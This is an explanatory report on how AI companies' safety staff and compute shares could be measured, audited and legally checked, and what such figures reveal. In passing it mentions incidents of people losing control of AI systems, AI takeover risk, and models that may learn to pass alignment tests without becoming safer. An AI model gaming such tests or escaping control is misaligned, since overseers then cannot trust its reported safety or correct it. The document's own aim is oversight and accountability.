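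A company's division of compute between models can change substantially within a week. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills, and it moved work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent.

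A safety share from that week could have been misleading. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, so other work on Astra probably had to wait longer. Suppose safety research had 10 of every 100 Astra chips before the move and kept 7 of them. With about 41 of the 100 chips left, its share would have risen from 10 percent to 17 percent, even though it had lost 30 percent of its chips.

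July 13 to 20 may have been a more ordinary week at Anthropic. A company that chooses which week to report after the fact can pick a flattering one, but there is no sign that Anthropic did. It also used records from July to measure how much of its research is done by AI, so it may have picked the week for convenience.

If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic used far less than a third of its research compute for purely safety research that week, and the rest of the year would have to look very different for the annual average to come close to a third. The estimate also shows that a company can calculate such a share, which makes it harder for the companies that gave CBS News no number to argue that it can't be done.

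One week of data can't show a trend, though, and a trend would be more useful than a single figure for judging whether a company's priorities are changing. IT Home reported that Anthropic hopes to keep publishing these figures, and Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes, so it may well revise the definitions. If its next figure is 9 percent, a reporter should first check whether the company has started to count classifiers.

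## Getting a figure checked from outside

A reporter who asks a company what its safety figure includes usually has no way to check the answer. To confirm a compute share, an outsider would need a complete record of the work run on the company's chips, a rule for deciding which of that work was safety research, and enough access to see whether the company followed the rule. Confirming a headcount would take a staff list and some account of how the people on it spend their time.

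Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute, but they have to decide which chips to count. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the chips behind those sales belong in the developer's total, since the developer may be unable to move them to research. Anthropic pays for this compute, but OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment of this compute, so its totals for the two may cover different things. Such estimates can show whether a company's stated total is plausible, but not how the company divides it.

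### Recording and converting the compute

Dean and Larsen describe a procedure for producing the missing record. They designed it to verify that companies had slowed their capabilities research, but most of it could also be used to check what share of its resources a company devotes to safety.

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data. Each monitoring job's entry links to the work it monitors, and each research job's entry links to the AI agent that started it, if there was one. The log can't include everything, because some customers use the models on terms that stop the company from keeping their text.

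The plan's six sample entries range from 0.4 GPU-hours for one customer's use to 96,000 for a research job. The two research jobs make up over 99 percent of the hours. If real logs are at all similar, an auditor could cover most of the research compute by examining the largest jobs.

Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit. The conversion rates it chooses can considerably change safety's share of the total. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 300 hours on a newer chip. If the company counts the newer chip as three H100s, safety gets 10 percent of the compute. If it counts the chip as two, safety gets about 14 percent. More than one rate may be defensible, because chips differ in which jobs they do fastest.

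The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort its work into capabilities research and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new ones not yet in service.

### Publishing the result and testing it

The published report would give the division of compute, the method used to calculate it, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that weren't capabilities research. The company would pick these at random, weighted by the compute each used, so a project that used a tenth of all non-capabilities compute would have a one in ten chance of selection at each draw.

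This sampling takes little effort and is fairly good at catching mislabeled projects. If a company has wrongly labeled a tenth of the compute in this category, 30 independent draws have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If it has mislabeled only 1 percent, the chance is about 26 percent per report, but if it kept doing this, a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include at least one such project. Readers would still have to recognise the problem from a description the company wrote.

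Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. One basic test is to compare the hours in the log with the hours the company's chips could supply. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If its log, including idle time, adds up to only 30 million, the auditor should ask about the other 3.6 million. Purchase records and electricity bills can help confirm the number of chips.

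Dean and Larsen argue that these four steps wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to make their capabilities research look small. They estimate, based on reasoning rather than a trial, that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

An error of 6 percent would be tolerable for their purpose. In their two examples, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, and an audit with that error could still tell them apart. A safety share is much smaller, so anyone who wants to apply the estimate to safety research has to find out whether the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute or to the amount being measured. If it refers to all compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research in their first example,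 and the audit couldn't establish that the company did any such research. If it refers to the amount being measured, that 4 percent would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

### Why classification is the hardest step

An auditor can check most of the log against physical evidence, such as whether the chips exist and whether they are drawing power. But the auditor can't determine from physical evidence whether an experiment was safety research. That depends on what the researchers were trying to learn and what the company later does with the result, which may be unknown when the experiment runs. For example, a study of how a model stores facts could help to detect deception, and a year later it could help someone train a better model.

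Small sorting mistakes also have a large effect, because there is so much more capabilities research than safety research. The same example has 64 units of capabilities research and 4 of other research. If the reviewers misclassify 5 percent of each, they move 3.2 units out of capabilities research and only 0.2 units into it. The company then reports 7 units of other research instead of 4, an overstatement of 75 percent.

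A loose definition of safety research is enough to verify a slowdown, but measuring a safety share requires a more precise one, which Dean and Larsen's scheme doesn't quite provide. Their "other research" category covers all research with minimal benefit to capabilities, whether or not it makes AI safer, so an audited figure for it would be an upper limit on the amount of purely safety research.

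A company can misreport without lying, by describing borderline work generously or by having work done on compute that falls outside the count. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, because an explicit statement is easier to punish if it turns out to be false. They also expect that chief executives who have to make such statements will order their own checks.

### What each route can compel

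No law requires a company to follow this scheme, so reporters and officials have to check figures in other ways. These differ mainly in whether the company must answer and what it risks by answering falsely.

| Route | Can it force a company to give a safety figure? | What a false figure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual legislators | No | Mainly reputation |
| Subpoena from a congressional committee | Yes, if the committee asks for the figure | Prosecution |
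| Nonprofit's questionnaire | No | Reputation |
| Evaluators inside the company | No, they work by agreement | Public contradiction |
| California's SB 53 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if regulators need it to judge compliance | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Stock market filing | Only if investors would consider it important | Lawsuits and penalties |

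The five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024 had less power to check its answers than a committee would. A committee can demand documents and put executives under oath. The federal law on false statements also covers committee investigations, but it may not cover a reply to a letter that a few members sent on their own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentions that the House science committee met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI on September 15 about incidents in which people lost control of AI systems. That meeting was a briefing, but if the committee wanted compute figures, it could ask for the logs behind them.

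The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sends companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices. One part of the 2025 questionnaire covered safety practices, frameworks and teams. Because every company gets the same questions, the answers are easier to compare than figures that each company chose to release. But companies can decline to answer, as some have, and the experts who assign the grades can't check the answers against staff lists or compute logs.

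### Evaluators inside the company

When Anthropic published its estimate that safety research used about 6 percent of its research compute, it also planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations. They would have access similar to its internal risk assessment teams' and would monitor measurements such as how compute is divided. This is the most promising way to get a figure checked, because the evaluators could recalculate the share from internal records.

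Anthropic has carried out part of the plan. On September 18, it announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes, the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

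METR had been studying Anthropic since August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week project in which METR reviewed data on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project shows that a company can let outsiders see the kinds of records they would need to audit the safety share, though this project wasn't such an audit.

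The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

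Redaction would interfere less with checking a percentage. Anthropic regards information about its compute as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator could report, for example, that it had recalculated the share of compute used for safety and got between 5 and 7 percent, without publishing the underlying GPU-hours.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case that shows what this access can add. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public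 statement was defensible, but people who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that publishes such a finding is more useful than one that only confirms what the company has announced.

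Still, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that METR came at Anthropic's invitation. Companies can generally stop inviting evaluators. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but if nobody can enforce that pledge, it has the same weakness as a compute pledge.

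Another difficulty is who pays the evaluator. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support them.

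### False statements under California and EU law

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting their compute reports in these frameworks. The law lists what a framework must describe, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors, but the list doesn't include staff numbers or a compute share.

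The more useful part of SB 53 is its rule on false statements, which forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. A false safety share given in an interview might or might not count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. The case against a false figure would be much stronger if the company had promised in its framework to report the share accurately.

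The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect an honest mistake in sorting research. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalty is small by comparison, so it makes sense that Dean and Larsen treat SB 53 as a starting point and want to move the reports to a channel with more serious liability.

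The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers safety resources. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing severe risks. The measure doesn't set a minimum or require companies to publish what they allocate.

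The AI Act itself has more force, because it lets the European Commission request the information it needs to judge whether a company complies and fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, a fine of 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. The Commission could therefore ask for a safety headcount or compute share and have a good chance of getting a careful answer. But it has to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the answer.

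### What a stock market filing adds

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. Investors could recover only losses connected to a false statement, but those losses could still be far above California's limit.

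This liability makes companies precise about what investors care about. Rijo reports that Anthropic's original filing left the total for its purchase commitments and leases blank, but the first amendment, a week later, put it at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A filing can also reveal information about safety. In the same amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

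Public financial filings won't necessarily reveal a company's safety budget. SEC rules require a company to disclose its total number of employees where that matters for understanding the business, but they don't require a separate count of safety staff. Accounting rules require a total for research and development, but not a split between safety and capabilities. The compute commitments that Rijo reports are also company-wide, so no one can derive a safety share from them.

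The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's commitment to safety in terms of legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't require a particular number of safety staff or chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. None of his ten main takeaways from the filing is a figure for safety staff or spending, but a reporter should search the whole of the latest version, including the notes to the accounts, before writing that it contains no such figure.

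Even if a filing included a safety share, an auditor might not have checked it. Financial auditors examine the annual accounts, and Anthropic's third-quarter figures were unaudited. An auditor can also confirm that a company spent $5 billion on compute without knowing which experiments ran on it.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years, with facts measured against standards that its board chooses. Anthropic intends to publish such a report every year. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Anthropic's board could adopt an audited safety share as one of its standards, but nobody can force it to.

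### Why a headcount is hard to audit

An executive can state a headcount from memory, and a reporter can print it without explaining a unit. But a headcount is harder to check than a compute share in one important respect. Companies can log computer use automatically, but few record what each researcher does every hour, and most researchers would dislike having to supply that record.

Payroll records can confirm how many people work at a company, but not which of them work on safety. Job titles help only a little, because two people called "research engineer" may do quite different jobs, and one of them may move from safety to product work mid-project without a change of title.

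An auditor could treat the staff list much as Dean and Larsen treat projects. The company would write down its definition of safety work, name everyone it counts, and state what fraction of each person's time it counts as safety work. The auditor would choose 30 names at random and ask each person, and separately their manager, what that person had worked on in the past month. If six of the 30 had done no safety work, the auditor would guess that about a fifth of the people listed didn't belong, though with a sample that small the true share could easily be a tenth or a third. The auditor would also need to interview some staff who weren't on the list, to find people the company had missed.

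### What public traces can support

Without that access, reporters have to rely on public evidence about staff, such as job listings. Listings show which skills a company wants and sometimes how it divides its teams, but not how many people it employs. The 32 safeguards openings that Axios counted at Anthropic in July could have been new posts or replacements for people who had left. A company can also hire several people through one listing, or leave a listing up for months and hire nobody.

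Author lists are better evidence that specific people worked on safety research. If 40 of a company's employees are named on its safety papers in a year, at least 40 contributed to that research, though some may have spent only a few days on it. The reporter has to remove outside collaborators and check who has since left. The method also misses most safeguards staff, who rarely publish, and people whose work the company keeps secret, which is common in testing for dangerous capabilities.

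Staff profiles on networking sites cover more kinds of jobs, but people write their own and often forget to update them. They are most useful for following named individuals. If a reporter has a list of a team's members from January and a third of them list new employers by July, that is decent evidence of departures, even if the reporter doesn't know the size of the whole team.

Comparing two sources can give a rough estimate of how many people are missing from both. Suppose a reporter finds 40 names in author lists and 50 in profiles, with 20 names in both. Half of the authors have profiles, so the 50 people with profiles may be about half of the team, which would then have about 100 people. This estimate assumes that publishing papers and keeping a profile are unrelated. Researchers who publish are probably more likely to keep a profile, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate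 too low. A careful reporter would write that public records identify 70 people and that the team is probably larger.

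## Deciding what a number says about safety

An auditor could confirm that a company uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety without knowing whether 6 percent is a lot, because the industry has no accepted standard. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several, most of them between a quarter and a third, but they chose those numbers for different reasons and applied them to different totals.

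### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field like his co-author Hinton. Their 2023 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 version described this amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

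The argument was that safety research got too small a share. The paper estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Jan Brauner, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford statement that the field treated safety and ethics as an afterthought while it pushed capabilities further. Giving safety a third would correct this, though calling that share "comparable" is generous, since capabilities research could still get twice as much. But the group didn't work out how much safety research the problem needs, and Hinton had earlier suggested about half.

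The one-third that Bengio's group asked for is a share of money, including salaries, and it covers ethical use as well as safety. Anthropic's 6 percent covers only compute for purely safety research. The gap between the two figures is large enough to report, but it would be wrong to write that Anthropic does a fifth of what the group asked for.

A press release for the *Science* version, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, called for technology companies to commit at least a third of "their budgets", without specifying AI research. That is a much bigger demand on a company like Google, which spends heavily on things other than AI.

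BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in June that Hinton doubted companies would choose to set aside roughly a third of their computing resources for safety testing, but was more hopeful if they were all required to. He thought that if one big company dropped out of the race, the others would keep going. On this view, the one-third share is a rule for the whole industry. A company that falls short of it may have leaders who care little about safety, or leaders who think they would lose to a rival if they went first. Hinton still gave CBS News about the same fraction in 2025.

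### Minimum shares set by law

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's plan, released *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper suggests that the government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research.

The 25 percent minimum is an example. Companies would start at about 5 percent, so little would be lost if they secretly used all of it to improve capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum once the arrangement was producing progress on safety without too much progress on capabilities. The group projects that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute for capabilities research would, effectively doubling the amount that the rule appears to allow.

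These are shares of all compute, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute. With 25 units for safety and 5 for capabilities, safety would take 83 percent of research compute. The starting minimum is much closer to current practice, since Anthropic's 6 percent may be about 4 percent of all its compute.

By November, Dean and Larsen had shifted from a minimum share of compute for safety to a maximum share for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the takeoff of automated AI research by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. A company could comply with such a cap by giving all the freed compute to its customers and none to its safety researchers.

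### The comparison with nuclear plants

On November 19, a user of the online forum LessWrong also proposed 25 percent, but for a different reason. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wrote that nuclear plants often put 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs into safety, and chose 25 percent as the midpoint. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for how capable a model is. The strongest public model at the time of the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance scored 169.

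The choice of 205 also comes from nuclear power. ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in the Binance theft, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as one at 169. A loss 150 times as large as Binance's would be $450 billion to $900 billion, about the scale of Chernobyl. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

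The comparison has some value because, if the cost figures are right, it shows that an industry with a small chance of terrible accidents can spend a fifth or more of its construction budget on preventing them. A technology company that calls 25 percent unthinkable would have to explain why its product is less dangerous than a reactor or cheaper to make safe.

Nuclear reactor spending is a poor guide to the right percentage for AI safety research. Much of a reactor's safety budget pays for equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as backup cooling and a containment building, while AI safety researchers are still trying to find out what works. The closer match at an AI company would be classifiers and monitoring, which most published figures for safety research's share of resources exclude.

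Safety can also take up a high share of costs because a project was built badly. a16z, a venture capital firm, writes that American regulators often forced design changes on reactors during construction, and that services and financing now make up the largest part of a new plant's price. As an investor, a16z has an interest in lighter regulation, but its point about timing is sound. A safety feature costs more to add to a half-built plant than to include in a new design, and the extra spending doesn't make the plant any safer.

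The most serious problem is that the 25 percent nuclear plants spend on safety results from regulators' requirements for how a plant is designed and run. Regulators don't set the percentage, and the plant's owner pays whatever it costs to meet the requirements. Applying the percentage to AI companies without similar requirements would copy the amount spent but not the safety measures it pays for at a nuclear plant.

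ptd doesn't claim that 25 percent would be enough. The post describes it as a modest demand that companies might accept, and that could set a precedent for stricter ones.

### What more safety compute does in Gan's model

None of these proposals calculates how much risk a given share would remove. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to do this with a mathematical model.

Gan's starting case is a company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its compute doubles every six months. In 18 months it goes from AI that can do all of its programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. During that time people might permanently lose control of AI, and the danger grows as the models improve. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so a discovery in the second month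 protects people for longer than the same discovery in the fifteenth.

A company can take the extra compute for safety from customers without delaying better models. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each improvement, but the company also runs each dangerous model for longer. Customers then wait longer for the finished technology, and for the chips that become available once capabilities research no longer needs them.

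Gan calculates that if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of their service, the company could keep safety research at about 15 percent of compute throughout. The last column below shows the effect of taking the same amount from capabilities research instead.

| Use of compute | Starting case | Customers give way | Capabilities research gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 50% | 50% | 40.2% |
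| Safety research | 5% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Customers | 45% | 35.2% | 45% |
| Time to the final stage | 18 months | 18 months | About 19.2 months |

The delay in the last column is short because Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, and because the company's compute keeps growing. Even halving capabilities research would delay the final stage by only about four months.

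Whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research depends mainly on how much compute customers could use once capabilities research is over. If they could use more than about 64 percent of the total, delaying that research hurts them a lot, and the compute should come from their current share. If they couldn't, some should come from capabilities research too. The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with a larger share. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to things other than paying customers, and concludes that for such a company capabilities research is the better source. So a reporter who learns that a company has tripled its safety share should ask which other uses of compute it cut.

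If customers make the same sacrifice but the company does more of the safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. When Gan assumes a starting risk of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Allowing the company to cut capabilities research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point.

These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would lower the 75 percent to 40. The 40 percent also comes from the AI Futures Project, but for a different policy, in which outside assessors limit the risk a company may take. Gan therefore assumed from the start that safety research works, and how well. The total danger over the period falls by about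 half in both of Gan's cases because both use the same assumption about what a pause would achieve.

Gan also assumes that half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half is assumed to have diminishing returns to compute, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth. If Gan is right, a company with twice its rival's share is far from twice as safe, but nobody has measured the real relationship.

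Gan's model is still useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, but it can't support an unqualified claim that more safety compute would cut the risk of catastrophe by a third.

### What the number leaves out

The first argument against judging companies by these figures is that they don't measure the quality of the work. Two companies could each give 10 percent of their compute to safety research, and one could use it to confirm results that nobody doubted. A safeguard can also fail even when it has all its staff and chips. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest account of its risks, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. A headcount during that time would have included the people responsible for the classifiers.

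A share also doesn't show which problems the researchers work on. They might work on stopping today's chatbots from giving offensive answers and do nothing about systems that could escape human control, or the reverse.

Some of the most valuable safety measures use little of the safety team's compute. The AI Futures Project lists several, including choosing a model design that is less efficient but easier to monitor, and giving a named person the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. In a compute report, the less efficient design would appear as extra compute used to serve customers, and the power to withdraw a model wouldn't appear at all. Yet a company that gives someone this power and has a small safety team may well be safer than one with a large team that managers can ignore.

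People who argue about a company's commitment in detail tend to discuss decisions like these. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, such as supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected to how much compute the company uses to speed up AI research. Neither list, as Mowshowitz gives them, includes the number of safety staff or their share of compute.

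Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's examples had been expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. Expensive decisions therefore need interpreting too, though they at least show what a company did when safety conflicted with something else it wanted.

The share of compute a company spends on safety also becomes less informative once the company has to meet a minimum, because relabeling research is easier than changing it. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of all research that counts toward the minimum. A company that counted capabilities research would then bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

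That would discourage cheating, but it might make the research less useful. A company might keep its most advanced code out of experiments it had to publish, and safety researchers would then study models less like the ones it runs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would let outside auditors approve exceptions.

### When risk is low for another reason

A company's models can pose little risk for reasons unrelated to its safety effort, so low risk alone does not show that the company is working hard on safety.

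Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It gives three main reasons: the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and the company's protections would probably prevent most of the harm if they were. Good safety work could make the second and third reasons true, but the first depends mostly on how far AI has advanced.

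In METR's October review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

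Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the risk report, and they describe the review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The review is an expert judgment of Anthropic's own evidence, and it is more critical than the company's judgment.

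Anthropic's estimate that safety research got 6 percent of its research compute comes from the same summer. The two findings together don't show that 6 percent is enough to keep the risk low. If METR is right, the risk might have been about as low with 3 percent, because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. For the models of 2027, 6 percent could be far too little.

Rising risk doesn't prove that a company is neglecting safety either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". A company's models can become more dangerous even while its safety team doubles in size, if capabilities improve faster than the team can learn to control them.

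It is hard to study whether more safety staff or compute leads to safer AI. Companies with the most powerful models have the most reason to hire safety researchers, so a simple comparison might show that companies with larger safety teams have more dangerous models. A fair study would have to compare models of similar ability, and define safety work and measure harm the same way for every company. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the worst outcomes haven't happened, so there is very little data. None of the proposed shares of staff or compute is based on such a study. A reporter who writes that a bigger team made a company's AI safer is making a reasonable guess about cause and effect.

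### Why inputs are still worth watching

Defenders of these figures can reply that the alternatives are worse. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. A good score may therefore be no more reliable than a compute share, and harder for a reporter to question.

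The AI Futures Project calls compute shares and similar limits "imperfect proxies" for lower risk, and would prefer a legal limit on the risk itself, such as 1 percent a month. It points to American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But aircraft makers can test parts until they break and learn from a long record of flights. Assessors would have to estimate the risk from AI in advance, because nobody could correct the estimate after losing control. Companies would also press them to give low estimates. The group recommends compute shares as an earlier step partly because an auditor can verify them.

 

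Inputs such as staff and compute also limit what a team can achieve, although a large budget doesn't guarantee useful results. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a month can't run on fifty, however good the researchers are.

A sharp fall in safety compute is informative even when nobody knows the right level. Suppose safety's share of a company's research compute drops from 6 percent to 1 percent in a year, while its total research compute doubles. If the company started with 100 units of research compute, safety research has gone from 6 units to 2. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as the end of one very large experiment, but it should be able to name the experiment.

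Companies have reasons to make their safety work look larger and little reason to make it look smaller. When a company's own figures show a steep drop under an unchanged definition, the drop is probably real, but a rise of the same size needs more checking.
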